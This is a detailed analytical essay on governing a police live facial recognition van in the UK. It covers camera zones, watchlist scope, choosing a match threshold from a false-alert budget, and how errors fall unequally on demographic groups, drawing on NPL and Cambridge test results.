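A street name and a date do not define precisely enough where and when people may be scanned. In London, police may place cameras inside a hotspot or on access routes within about 300 metres of it. Adding a margin of that width around a hotspot hexagon makes the total area about seven times as large, though cameras may be placed only on access routes in the added part. The authorisation for the van should include a map showing its parking bay, the direction of each camera and the outline of the recognition zone.

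The outline matters because a camera may capture people whom nobody intended to search. The London policy treats hospitals, places of worship, schools, legal advice centres and polling stations as inherently sensitive, because being there can reveal something private about a person. Officers should consider this, but the policy does not ban cameras nearby. A clearer rule for the van would keep the entrances of such places outside the zone. People also need a practical way round, and the railway force's policy requires reasonable alternative routes. Under that policy, commanders should also tell officers that they have no power to make anyone cooperate with the cameras.

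Even if the software immediately deletes an unmatched person's template, the police may keep video of that person. British Transport Police keep footage from the cameras for 31 days. In London the software blurs unmatched faces for anyone who views the footage, but an auditor should ask whether the original recording is blurred too. If it isn't, and no rule forbids retrospective searches of the footage, an investigator could later search for the identity of someone the live system had not matched.

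The rules on purpose should therefore name the actions and databases that are off limits. The van's software should have no connection to the Police National Database, passport photographs or immigration records. Officers should not treat a covered face or a change of route as grounds for a stop. Carlo said she saw an officer try to stop a passer-by near London Bridge on such grounds. Holgate and Farbey refused to admit her statement because it concerned how officers applied the policy, not whether the policy was clear enough. In an assurance case, however, the scope subclaim is about how officers apply the policy.

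### How a growing scope appears in the records

Scope can expand without anyone approving a general expansion. This can happen when police fill a watchlist with a whole category of people, as South Wales Police did with its 536 suspects, or when they search for people they do not want to arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used live search to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching orders or notification requirements, according to the Home Office. The other 79 may have been correct matches, and checking on them may have been justified. But this was supervision of known offenders, which the van's three codes would not allow and which needs a separate justification from a search for people wanted by a court.

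The Metropolitan Police's public log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), contains several warning signs. On 6 January, for example, the watchlist held 16,843 images in Ilford, in east London, and 16,834 in Harrow, in the north-west. The two lists could contain different people, but their lengths would probably differ more if local suspects made up much of each. The similarity suggests that most names came from citywide categories, which the High Court has said the policy permits.

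The Metropolitan Police says in a press release, *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, that each watchlist is "bespoke" and that it deletes each one straight after use. Yet a list of 17,348 images appears in the log for Edmonton on 4 March, Leyton on 14 April, and both Forest Gate and Marble Arch on 3 June. Lists on the days around the later dates were about 400 to 500 images longer. The force may have reused an old list, or somebody may have copied the wrong number into the log, which also has several obviously mistyped dates. The claimants in the London case pointed to similar repetitions in 2023 and 2024. The judges agreed that coincidence did not easily explain them but could not reach a conclusion on the evidence they had. An auditor could settle whether a list was reused by comparing the lists' digital fingerprints, short codes that change if even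 one image changes. The force can keep these codes after it has deleted the images.

Growth in the watchlists is easier to see. London's lists rose from about 16,800 images in early January to about 18,500 in early September, an increase of 10%, despite shrinking by about 400 images around 1 May. Zoë Garbett, a member of the London Assembly, told Computer Weekly in February that nearly every watchlist was larger than the one before, which overstates the pattern in the 2026 log. The Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) shows a more abrupt change. The watchlist for Manchester city centre held 2,823 images on 8 December 2025 and 9,233 four days later. The next day, the watchlist for a shopping precinct in Pendleton held 2,734. The police may have had a good reason to triple the city centre list, but the total doesn't show what it was. A count for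 each reason code would show which category had grown.

Most people on such lists are nowhere near the cameras. A statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission analysed 130 London deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, when the lists averaged 15,537 people. Positive identifications averaged about nine people a day, equal to 0.06% of the length of the list. Such a low percentage gives the authorising officer a reason to ask which categories the people identified came from, and to remove the categories that never produce a useful match. It is not a fault in itself, because no deployment will find everyone on its list.

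### Testing a claim of necessity on the railway

The British Transport Police began a pilot at London stations on 11 February 2026, with a narrower list of offences than London's police force used. To establish necessity, its policy required reasons to expect wanted people to pass through, such as a nearby address, past offending in the area or specific intelligence. But the policy also accepted "the transient nature of criminal mobility on the railways" as a reason. That would be true of any large station, so the force could use it to justify a deployment without knowing anything about the people on the list.

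By 24 June, partway through the trial of more than 500,000 faces described earlier, the force had scanned more than 330,000 faces, with no correct alerts and one false one. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports these figures, attributing them to the force and crediting the newspaper Metro.

As a rough comparison, the Metropolitan Police log records 21 true alerts from about 65,500 faces across four hotspot deployments at King's Cross, Paddington and Waterloo between April and June. At that rate, 330,000 faces would have produced about 105. The London lists held almost 18,000 images, whereas the railway force's policy describes lists of several hundred to a few thousand. Even if the railway force's lists were only a tenth as long as London's, and the people on them were equally likely to pass, it could have expected about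 ten true alerts, so bad luck is unlikely to explain why it had none.

The people on the list may seldom have used those stations, or they may have seen the signs and taken another route. The system may also have failed to recognise them as they walked past, which the force could check from the volunteer tests its policy provides for. If the system recognised most of the volunteers, the fault probably lay in the choice of people or places. If it missed many, the trial was a poor test of whether wanted people used the stations.

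A pilot is meant to find such things out, so the force was not necessarily wrong to run one that had a bad result, but it could not use this pilot to support a claim that the same deployment was necessary. A future claim would need different evidence, including how many people on the watchlist officers found by ordinary means during the same months. The policy commits the force to publishing the watchlist size, threshold, alerts and estimated number of faces for each deployment, and British Transport Police have promised a full assessment. An outsider would need both the published figures and the assessment to judge what went wrong.

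Before the first Saturday, the van's authorising officer should write down the expected number of correct alerts, which is about 16 a day on the top claim's figures. If the van produced only one or two, the officer would have to revise the estimate and reconsider whether the benefit justified scanning 20,000 people.

### Three rules for the van

The first rule controls the list:

> Every entry has a code W, S or M, an expiry date and an image from a permitted source. Staff confirm on the morning of use that the ground for each entry still applies. An inspector approves every entry for a child.

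Software can reject entries with missing fields, but it cannot detect errors in the database that supplied them. Someone outside the operation should therefore draw 200 entries at random each Saturday before the van starts and trace each one to the original court or police record. If 2% of the list (360 entries) were out of date, a sample of 200 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one outdated entry. If only 0.5% were out of date, the chance would be about 63%, which is a reason to repeat the check weekly and combine the results.

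The second rule controls the cameras:

> The van searches only from the marked bay, between 10am and 6pm, within the zone on the published map. The system immediately deletes the template of every unmatched person.

Time and location logs would show that a van was in the wrong place, but not that someone had turned a camera too far. A staff member on the test list should therefore walk just outside the edge of the zone, and pass the van again after 6pm. An alert on either occasion is a breach. At the end of the day, an engineer who does not work for the vendor should inspect the system to confirm that the templates of people who did not cause an alert have been deleted.

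The third rule controls use:

> Police use the van only to find people on that day's list. They do not connect it to another database, search its footage for anyone else, or stop a person for avoiding the cameras. An investigator may use footage of a crime committed in the High Street that day if a superintendent approves in writing.

The exception exists because officers would be under great pressure to break an absolute rule if the cameras had recorded a stabbing. To find other uses of the footage, an auditor can compare the log of everyone who opened it with the written approvals, and check the force's retrospective search system for images that came from the van. Neither check would show that an officer had stopped someone for pulling up a scarf, so the auditor also needs a sample of body-worn video from encounters that did not follow an alert.

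## Choosing a match threshold from the false alerts that can be accepted

The van's top claim allows 20 false alerts over ten Saturdays. This is its error budget, the number of false alerts that the responsible person has agreed in advance to accept in a given period. The force should set the budget first and derive the threshold from it. If the technical lead starts from the software's test results instead, almost any error rate will come to look acceptable.

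After the authorising officer has agreed the limit on false alerts, the technical lead estimates how many faces the van will scan and how many images the list will hold. The lead then uses an independent test to find a threshold that keeps false alerts within that limit, and checks how many listed people the system would miss at that threshold. Finally, the force records who approved the threshold and why.

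### Agreeing the budget

The top claim allows at most five mistaken approaches, and officers should reject three in four false matches, so the van can be allowed up to 20 false matches. The count has to include the false matches that officers reject on the screen, because officers checking in more of a hurry could have approached any of those people.

National guidance is much looser. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) suggests a false alert rate of 0.1% (1 in 1,000) or less in most scenarios, and leaves the decision on what is acceptable to the senior officer responsible for the system. With 20,000 people walking past each day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 20 false alerts a day and use up the van's whole allowance on the first Saturday.

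In *Equality impact assessment*, Jennings (2026), the officer who authorises Essex Police's deployments, says the force's error rate is well below "the national and legal requirement". If Jennings means the College's figure of 1 in 1,000, this overstates its status. The College presents the figure as what "operational experience to date suggests", and no force should treat it as a legal limit that makes any lower rate acceptable.

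### Estimating the crowd and the list

The basic formula is short:

```
expected false alerts = faces scanned × FPIR(N, T)
```

FPIR, the false alert rate, depends on N, the number of images on the list, and T, the threshold.

The number of faces can vary a great deal even in one street. In the Metropolitan Police log for 2026, deployments in North End, Croydon, range from 7,720 faces to 41,392. The technical lead should therefore plan for the busiest likely Saturday as well as a typical one. Software may also count someone twice if they pass behind a bus shelter or appear on two cameras, which makes the false alert rate look lower than it is.

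A longer list produces more false alerts because each face is compared with more images. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is p, the chance of at least one false match among N images is 1 − (1 − p)^N. While that chance is small, it is almost exactly N × p, so a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false alerts. The College's guide says that list size affects the number of false alerts "to a lesser extent" than the number of faces does, but by this arithmetic doubling the list has about the same effect as doubling the number of faces.

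The arithmetic assumes that the software searches a list by comparing each entry separately. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* reports that Patrick Grother, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said some developers build their search differently. A force using such software should ask for test results at two list lengths.

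### Reading the threshold off a test

The most useful public test for the van is the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). Essex Police uses Corsight's software. The laboratory (NPL) used video from five real police deployments in the summer of 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff. During those deployments, 401 recruited people, mostly extras from acting agencies with some police cadets, joined the crowd and walked past the cameras about ten times each, for a total of 3,988 walks.

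NPL ran the video through Corsight's software twice. In the first run, the list held photographs of the 401 volunteers and about 180,000 police custody images of other people, so NPL could count how often the software recognised a volunteer. In the second, the list held only the custody images, so any match with a volunteer was false. NPL ignored alerts for ordinary members of the public because it could not tell who they were.

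The list was far longer than any that police use, so that the test would produce enough errors to count. NPL then estimated the false alert rate for 18,000 images by dividing the measured rate by ten, and did not run the software with the shorter list.

| Threshold | Volunteers recognised (TPIR) | False alerts in the test | Estimated false alert rate with 18,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 |
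| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | below 1 in 20,000 |

Raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves the false alerts, while the share of people recognised falls much more slowly.

Suppose the van's software performs exactly as Apollo 4 did. With 20,000 passers-by, 20 of them on the list, a typical Saturday would look like this:

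| Threshold | Listed people found, out of 20 | False alerts a day | False alerts in ten Saturdays | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 105 | 64% |
| 55 | 17.9 | 3.5 | 35 | 84% |
| 60 | 17.3 | 1 | 10 | 95% |

The draft claim for the van sets the threshold at 55 and allows 20 false alerts. The claim would probably be false, because on these figures the force should expect 35. If officers rejected three in four false alerts, they would approach about nine people by mistake, rather than the five expected from 20 false alerts.

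A threshold of about 58 would reduce the expected number of false alerts to 20, but the total would still exceed the limit of 20 by chance in more than four out of ten such series of Saturdays. At 60, the expected number is ten, and the chance of exceeding 20 is about 1 in 600 if false alerts occur independently. Of the settings in the table, 60 is therefore the one that fits the limit.

The force could also keep the threshold at 55 and shorten the list. A list of about 5,000 images would cut the expected number of false alerts to ten without making the software worse at recognising the people who remain on the list. The authorising officer would have to decide whether the other 13,000 images could be left out.

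### Checking the misses

Raising the threshold from 55 to 60 would mean that the van misses about one more person every two Saturdays, or five over the whole operation, and would avoid about 25 false alerts. The authorising officer has to weigh the missed people against the false alerts, and should see the loss as a number of people rather than as a change from 89.3% to 86.7%.

Essex Police faced a similar choice and asked Paul Taylor, the national Police Chief Scientific Adviser, to interpret NPL's results. According to Jennings, Taylor advised against a threshold below 50 without an exceptional need, or above 55 because the system would miss more offenders. Lowering the threshold to 51 would bring a 1.7% gain in identifications, which Taylor thought was not necessarily worth a 0.23% increase in false alarms.

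The first of those percentages is a share of the few listed people who pass, and the second is a share of everyone else. The second appears to come from the test with 180,000 images, whereas Essex's lists have averaged about 2,000, so the increase in Essex would be about 0.0026%. Taylor's conclusion still holds after this correction. An average Essex deployment scans about 34,000 faces. At NPL's rates, a threshold of 51 would add nearly one false alert to each deployment but find one more listed person only about every 11 deployments.

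The advice against going above 55 applies less clearly to the van. At 55 with 2,000 images, the van can be expected to produce only about four false alerts in ten Saturdays, so a higher threshold would avoid few mistakes. It would avoid many more if the van used 18,000 images.

The larger doubt is whether software like this would find close to 89% of the listed people in the High Street. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that University of Cambridge researchers tested the Essex system with paid actors in 2025, also at a threshold of 55, and that it recognised only 50.7% of those on the watchlist. At that rate the van would find about ten of its 20 people, and the claim that it finds at least 80% would be false at any threshold of 55 or higher.

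NPL's conditions were favourable. The volunteers' list photographs were taken the same day, in good light, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. The streets were sunny, and the volunteers were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the cameras. The Cambridge test took place in February and may have used an earlier version of the software. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

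Limited evidence from Essex fits the lower figure better. After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, the force replayed that day's footage with the threshold at 40 instead of 55. The software repeated the original five alerts, including the false one, and produced four more. Staff thought the four extra alerts were probably for people on the list. If so, the system had found four listed people that day at 55 and missed four others. Based on NPL's results, the difference between the two settings should be much smaller, but eight people are too few to settle the matter.

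The van's force should therefore run its own test before the first Saturday. If about 100 different staff members each walk past the camera once and the system recognises 87 of them, the force can be reasonably confident that the true rate is at least 80%. It should use old photographs of the staff, to match the age of the images on the real list.

### Why the same threshold can give mostly right or mostly wrong alerts

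How likely an alert is to be right depends on how many listed people walk past as well as on the software:

```
true alerts = listed people who pass × TPIR

share of alerts that are right = true alerts ÷ all alerts
```

At a threshold of 55, the van would produce an average of 17.9 true alerts and 3.5 false ones, so about 84% would be correct. If only two listed people pass, the average number of true alerts falls to 1.8 while false alerts stay at 3.5, so only about 34% would be correct with the same software, threshold and list. The drop comes from a lower base rate, which is the share of listed people in the crowd.

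Real base rates vary at least this much. The Metropolitan Police log records 15 true alerts from 7,158 faces in Lewisham on 13 May 2026, and one from 28,189 faces at Leicester Square on 6 August, where the threshold was the same and the watchlist slightly longer. Per face scanned, true alerts were about 60 times as common in Lewisham. In the railway trial, the only alert that Big Brother Watch had reported by June was false.

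The commander therefore needs both an error budget for the van and an estimate of the share of alerts that will be right. The budget limits the harm to passers-by, and officers can use the estimate to judge how much to doubt an alert. If the first Saturday produces far fewer true alerts than expected, the commander should tell officers that each remaining alert is more likely to be wrong than they were told at the briefing.

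### What a record of no errors proves

NPL saw no false alerts at a threshold of 63, where the van would miss a few more matches. A test with no errors shows only that errors are probably rarer than some limit, so false alerts could still occur at that setting. The usual way to calculate the limit is the rule of three. If a system makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate is unlikely to be higher than about 3/n. The 3 comes from finding the error rate p that would produce no errors in n trials only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

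For NPL's 3,988 walks, the upper limit on the false alert rate is about 1 in 1,330 with 180,000 images, or 1 in 13,300 with 18,000. The van could therefore still produce up to 1.5 false alerts a day at a threshold of 63. NPL gives a rate below 1 in 20,000 for this setting. That estimate is reasonable because a higher threshold cannot produce more false alerts than the two at 60, but the absence of false alerts at 63 doesn't establish it on its own.

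Even the limit of 1.5 a day is too optimistic, because the 3,988 walks were not independent trials. A false match usually happens because someone looks like a person on the list, and they will look like that person every time they walk past. In NPL's results, three volunteers caused all seven false alerts at a threshold of 55, and one volunteer caused both of those at 60.

In the worst case, ten walks by one person provide no more information than one walk. The test then has only 401 trials, and the limit for the van rises to 1 in 1,340, or 15 false alerts a day. The defensible limit is between 1.5 and 15 false alerts a day. The estimate of one false alert a day at 60 has the same weakness, since it is based on a single volunteer's face. It is the best estimate available, and the force should check it against its own alerts from the first Saturday.

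Recruiting more people would improve such a test far more than asking the same people to walk past again. If 3,000 people each walked past once and produced no false alerts against 180,000 images, the rule of three would support a limit of 1 in 10,000 for a list of 18,000, which is the rate implied by the van's budget.

A trial at Holyhead, a ferry port in Wales, also produced no false alerts. Immigration officials scanned 7,512 faces there in November 2025, using a threshold of 0.64 and lists of 1,942 to 4,868 images, according to the Home Office's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026). The software was NEC's NeoFace V4, and the target was a false alert rate of 0.1%, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition*. By the rule of three, the true rate was probably no higher than 1 in 2,500, which is within the target of 1 in 1,000.

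It would be weak evidence for the van even if the van used NEC's software. The Holyhead lists averaged about 4,100 images, weighted by the number of faces scanned with each. For 18,000 images, the limit would be about 1 in 570, or 35 false alerts a day. Officials scanned another 2,752 faces in February 2026, again without a false alert, which tightens the limit only slightly. Two of the February entries record an intervention and an arrest but no alert. An auditor should resolve such errors before relying on the zeros in the same table.

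Testing volunteers with good photographs will not reveal every kind of false match. NPL saw none with a score above 61, but in August 2025, officers in Essex stopped someone because of a false match that scored 75.46, according to Jennings. The list image was a side view of a missing child who looked very similar to the person stopped. No threshold that NPL tested would have prevented this stop, but a rule against side-view images would have.

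### When street records look better than the test

Essex Police has had far fewer false alerts in the street than NPL's results would predict. By February 2026 the force had scanned 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments at a threshold of 55 and counted four false alerts. With lists of about 2,000 images, NPL's rate would have produced about 50. Scaled up to the van's longer list, the Essex rate implies about three false alerts in ten Saturdays at 55, well within the budget. Essex has scanned another 353,000 faces without a false match since restarting deployments in April, according to the company in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*.

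Whether this can be relied on for the van depends on which false alerts Essex counted. Essex Police's policy distinguishes the rate of all false alerts the system produces from the rate of those left after the operator has dismissed the obvious mistakes. Only the first rate can be compared with NPL's figure. In at least three of the four cases that Jennings describes, officers approached or stopped the wrong person. That proportion would be surprisingly high if the total included every false match that officers rejected on the screen.

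The same question applies to London's figures. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in a year. The force's log for January to mid-October 2026 lists 17 in the column for "confirmed" false alerts and none in the column for unconfirmed ones. Under the Essex policy, a false alert is confirmed when officers have spoken to the person. If the Met uses the word the same way, either its officers rejected no false matches on screen in those months or the log omits such rejections.

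Part of the gap between the test results and the street results has innocent explanations. For example, NPL's volunteers were more ethnically mixed than the population of Essex, and errors may not fall equally on all groups. But the main question is whether Essex Police's four false alerts include those that officers rejected before approaching anyone, and the van's technical lead can settle this by asking Essex Police. If they are included, the street results are good evidence for a threshold of 55. Without a clear answer, the force should start at 60.

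### Why limits for one-to-one checks cannot be used

*Position*, a paper on age estimation (Marshalkin, 2026), lists three official standards for face matching that look stricter than the College's 1 in 1,000. US federal guidelines for checking identity and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies ways of logging in to devices, both allow at most 1 false match in 10,000. The European Union's border system allows 1 in 2,000.

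These limits apply to one-to-one checks, which involve a single comparison. The van makes 18,000 comparisons for every passer-by. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, about 83% of innocent people would trigger an alert, or more than 16,000 a day. To meet the College's guide with 18,000 images, the software could make no more than about one false match per 18 million comparisons.

The purposes also differ. A false match on a phone or at a passport gate matters mainly when an impostor is trying to get through, and most users are not impostors. In the High Street, the system should match almost none of the people who pass.

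A vendor can therefore quote a true figure that is of no use for setting a limit on false alerts. Jennings's assessment includes NIST results with false match rates of around 1 in 1,000 for Corsight's software. NIST confirmed to Computer Weekly that this measure is for one-to-one checks, so the results do not measure how often the software would raise a false alert in a street. A reader who took them for false alert rates might think that the software met the College's guide.

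### Why a threshold belongs to one product

In an earlier version of its assessment, Essex Police said it would set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" because false matches were equally common across demographic groups at that level. The figure came from NPL's test of NEC's software, which the Metropolitan and South Wales forces use, but Essex had bought Corsight's software. Computer Weekly reported this after Big Brother Watch obtained the document.

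The same threshold number gives different false alert rates in NEC's and Corsight's software. NPL expected NEC's software, set at 0.6, to produce about 1 false alert in 6,000 with 10,000 images, which would be about 1 in 3,300 with 18,000. Corsight's figure at 60 is 1 in 20,000. A force that moved from one product to the other and kept the number would change its false alert rate about sixfold. This mistake is easy to make because both scales can run from 0 to 1, and Essex's documents write the same kind of setting sometimes as 55 and sometimes as 0.55.

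Police forces that use the same product have chosen different thresholds. Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reported in 2024 that South Wales usually set NEC's software to 0.62. Every deployment in London's 2026 log used 0.64. The forces may have different watchlists and crowds, and may accept different numbers of false alerts, so the difference doesn't show that either setting is wrong. The van's threshold should be based on a test of the software version named in the top claim.

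Essex later obtained relevant evidence. Its first small trial, in July 2024, used police officers and produced no false positives at 0.45. The force then chose 55 to be more cautious. That caution was justified because, by the rule of three, a clean result from a small trial is weak evidence about rare errors. The two larger tests followed. In minutes published by ecda, the county's data analytics partnership, an Essex data ethics committee noted that they gave "differing results and recommendations". The force had already scanned more than a million faces by the time NPL reported. For the van, the independent test should come before the first deployment.

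### Approving the threshold and controlling changes

The approval record for the van should fit on a page. It gives the budget and the reason for it, the expected number of faces, the maximum list length, the software version, the test, the chosen threshold, and the expected false alerts and misses. It also names the settings the force rejected. Jennings's assessment does this well, since anyone who disagrees with a threshold of 55 can see why the force decided against 51 and 60. The authorising officer signs the record, and the approval expires after the tenth Saturday.

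From then on, nobody should be able to change a setting informally. Essex's policy requires staff to log the threshold for each deployment and links new tests to changes in equipment, software or algorithms. The van needs similar rules, with a named person for each change:

| Change | Who may approve it | What the force does first |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | The technical lead, who informs the authorising officer | Recalculates the misses and repeats the staff test |
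| Lower threshold | The authorising officer, on the technical lead's written advice | Recalculates false alerts and checks errors by group at the new setting |
| More than 18,000 images | The authorising officer | Recalculates false alerts in proportion to the new length and confirms that they fit the budget |
| New software version or algorithm | The authorising officer, on the technical lead's written advice | Creates every template again from the original images, obtains a new independent test and chooses the threshold afresh |
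| New camera, lens or minimum image size | The technical lead | Repeats the staff test in the High Street, in similar light |

The first four changes affect terms in the top claim, so the force also has to revise the assurance case. The vendor should not be able to install updates remotely. Even an update intended to improve the software can make old results useless. After the Cambridge study, Corsight told Essex Police that it had changed its algorithm to reduce differences between groups. An auditor should ask whether NPL tested the version from before or after that change.

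In the last row of the table, the threshold stays the same but the image requirements change. After three false alerts in August 2025, Essex raised the minimum face size in the live video from 50 to 60 pixels and set a minimum of 100 pixels for list images. Both changes should reduce false matches, but the first may also make the system miss listed people who are further from the camera. Essex would need a new staff test to measure how many it misses.

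Lindsey Chiswick, then the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence, suggested in 2024 that police might lower the threshold during an emergency such as an ongoing terrorist attack. With all 18,000 images on the list, a threshold of 45 would produce about 24 false alerts a day for the van, and officers would have to follow them up during the emergency. At the same threshold, a list of only the ten most urgent suspects would produce about one false alert in 1.5 million faces. The van should therefore have an emergency rule that allows a lower threshold only with a short separate list, a superintendent's approval and an automatic return to the normal setting at the end of the day.

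To enforce these rules, the software should log each alert's score, the software version and the current threshold. If an auditor finds an alert that scored 52 on a day when the approved threshold was 60, somebody lowered the setting. An unapproved increase would not produce such an alert, so the auditor also has to compare the logged threshold with the signed approval at the start and end of each Saturday.

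## Testing whether errors fall more heavily on some groups

An approved threshold limits how many false alerts the van produces, but not who they fall on. If all 20 permitted false alerts fell on young Black women, the overall limit would still be met. The threshold subclaim therefore adds that false alerts do not fall disproportionately on any group. The force has to decide how large a difference counts as disproportionate before anyone can test this.

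### Two disparities with different victims

Unequal rates of false alerts harm people the police are not looking for. If the software confuses Black women with one another more often than it confuses White men with one another, officers are more likely to stop an innocent Black woman than an innocent White man.

Differences in true match rates between groups affect people on the watchlist. If the system recognises 94% of the listed Black men who pass and 86% of the listed White men, police will catch a larger share of the Black men, although both groups are equally wanted. The police would then be enforcing the law more effectively against one ethnic group than another, even though a suspect who is correctly recognised has little ground for complaint. Victims of the men the system missed would also lose out. When the police are looking for missing people, the disadvantage falls on the group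 the system recognises less well, because it is less likely to find a missing child from that group.

Groups usually differ more in their rates of false alerts than in their rates of misses. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) cites a large NIST study in which the gap was much larger for false positives, and the rate for one group could be 10 or even 100 times the rate for another.

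### What the laboratory found for each group

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) broke down its results for Corsight's software by sex, ethnic group and age. The table gives the rates for a list of 180,000 images.

| Group | Volunteers | Recognised at 55 | False alerts at 40 | False alerts at 50 | False alerts at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 89.2% | 4.34% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 45 | 92.4% | 2.00% | 0.44% | 0.22% |
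| Black women | 60 | 87.8% | 10.24% | 2.67% | 0.83% |
| Black men | 51 | 94.3% | 3.14% | 0.59% | 0.20% |
| White women | 82 | 88.8% | 0.24% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 86 | 86.5% | 0.35% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone | 401 | 89.3% | 2.93% | 0.52% | 0.17% |

The last row includes 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity, who were too few for a row of their own.

At a threshold of 50, Black women had a false alert rate of 2.67%, five times the overall rate. They accounted for about 16 of the 21 false alerts. The rate for all Black volunteers was 1.71%, so a force that tested only by ethnic group would have underestimated the rate for Black women.

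At a match threshold of 55, the false alert rate was 0.83% for Black women and 0.17% overall. But the percentages imply that one Black woman caused five of the seven false alerts, while a Black man and an Asian man caused one each. Another sample of 60 Black women might have included no one who triggered false alerts so often, or three such women.

A low overall rate can also hide a group's higher rate. About 4% of people in England and Wales are Black. In a crowd with the national mix, the rates at 40 would produce less than a third as many false alerts as NPL saw, because most passers-by would be White. But about a third of those false alerts would be for Black people.

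### How the watchlist changes the result

A false match is usually between two people of the same sex and ethnic group. If the watchlist holds twice as many images of Black men, each Black man who walks past has about twice as many people to be mistaken for, even if the software treats every group alike. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) calls this the watchlist imbalance effect.

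NPL's list had about 30,000 images from each of the six groups. A police watchlist is unlikely to be so balanced. If the van's watchlist of 18,000 images followed national arrest figures, about 180 would show Black women, 1,500 Black men and 12,500 White men. A balanced list of that size would have 3,000 images from each group.

This rough calculation assumes that every false match is between people in the same group. Compared with a balanced list, the false alert rate would then be about a sixteenth as high for Black women and about four times as high for White men. If NPL's results at 40 were adjusted in this way, Black men would be the worst-affected group, with White men close behind. The software would still be as likely to confuse one Black woman with another, but there would be few Black women on the list.

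The van's force therefore can't assume that the worst-affected group in NPL's test would also be the worst affected in the High Street. It needs to count its own list by group. Essex Police says it does not normally collect this information, because it chooses people for its lists using crime data and intelligence rather than personal characteristics. That is a good reason not to use ethnicity when choosing whom to list, but the force can still count the list afterwards.

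### Why "not significant" does not mean "no difference"

NPL calls a system equitable if differences between groups are not statistically significant, or if they are significant but have a negligible effect on the people concerned. To judge whether the effect is negligible, it applies the College of Policing's guide of 1 false alert in 1,000 to the worst-affected group.

The software passed at match thresholds of 55 and 60 because the differences between groups were not significant. At 50, the difference in false alerts was significant. The software failed at that threshold with 18,000 images, because the estimated false alert rate for Black women was 1 in 375, but passed with 1,800 images, when the rate was about 1 in 3,700.

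The weakness in the first part of the rule is that a vendor could improve its chance of passing by testing fewer people. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large between groups with the same true rate. Chance can easily produce large differences in a small sample, so even a large gap may not be significant. At 55, the false alert rate was 0.54% for Black volunteers and zero for White ones, and NPL's test across the three ethnic groups was not significant. With about three times as many volunteers and the same pattern of results, the gap between Black and White volunteers would probably have been significant.

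The recognition rates show the same problem. Black volunteers were 3.2 percentage points more likely than White volunteers to be recognised at thresholds of both 40 and 55. The differences between ethnic groups were statistically significant at 40 but not at 55, where results varied more from person to person. Anyone who read "not significant" as "equal" would wrongly conclude that raising the threshold had removed the gap.

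A test with no false alerts can mislead in the same way. Writing about NPL's earlier test of NEC's software, the trade news site ID Tech said the possibility of bias was "completely eliminated" at 0.64, because there were no false positives. The equivalent setting for Corsight's software is 63. Only 60 Black women took part, and if each woman's ten walks count as one trial, the rule of three puts the upper limit on their false alert rate at 5% for a list of 180,000 images. For the van's list, the limit is 1 in 200, five times the College's figure.

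NPL has a reasonable reply. It acknowledges that seven false alerts are too few to reveal differences at a threshold of 55, and it also tested the software at lenient thresholds, where errors are common enough to compare. At 40, differences by sex, age and ethnic group were all significant. NPL also goes further than the College by applying the limit of 1 in 1,000 to the worst-affected group instead of the whole crowd.

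The tests at lower thresholds are valuable, but they are evidence against equal error rates at 55. The rate for Black women was 3.5 times the overall rate at 40, 4.2 times at 45 and about five times at 50 and 55. These results overlap, since a false alert at 55 also counts at every lower threshold, but they don't suggest that the gap closes as the threshold rises. Most likely, the difference still exists at 55 and the test was too small to confirm it.

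The limit for the worst-affected group gives better protection, but the software only just meets it. With 18,000 images, the estimated rate for Black women at 55 is 1 in 1,200. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary between samples, is as large as the estimate. A rate two standard errors above the estimate would be 1 in 400.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The force first decides the largest difference in error rates between groups that it would accept, then has to show that the whole plausible range for the true difference lies within that limit. A small sample widens the range and makes the test harder to pass, so a vendor gains nothing by recruiting fewer people.

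### Why two tests of the same supplier's software disagreed

In the Cambridge test that recognised only about half of the listed people, Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey sent 188 actors past police vans in Chelmsford. According to Jennings, the system would have recognised about ten more Black people than White people if 100 listed people from each group had passed. This difference was statistically significant, and Essex Police paused its deployments after receiving the results. NPL found a smaller difference in the same direction, which was not significant.

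The two results are more compatible than they look. If match scores in each group follow a bell curve, and the curve for Black people is a quarter of a standard deviation higher, then in conditions where the system recognises 50% of White people, it would recognise 60% of Black people. In easier conditions where it recognises 88% of White people, it would recognise about 92% of Black people. The gap is smaller because there is less room for improvement. NPL's actual figures were 88% and 91%. Its sample was also too small to rule out either no gap or a gap of about seven points.

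Differences in place, weather and perhaps software version may also have contributed. NPL's recognition rates ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on one day at Piccadilly Circus. More Black volunteers attended on the Piccadilly day, so part of the gap in NPL's results may be due to the conditions rather than the software.

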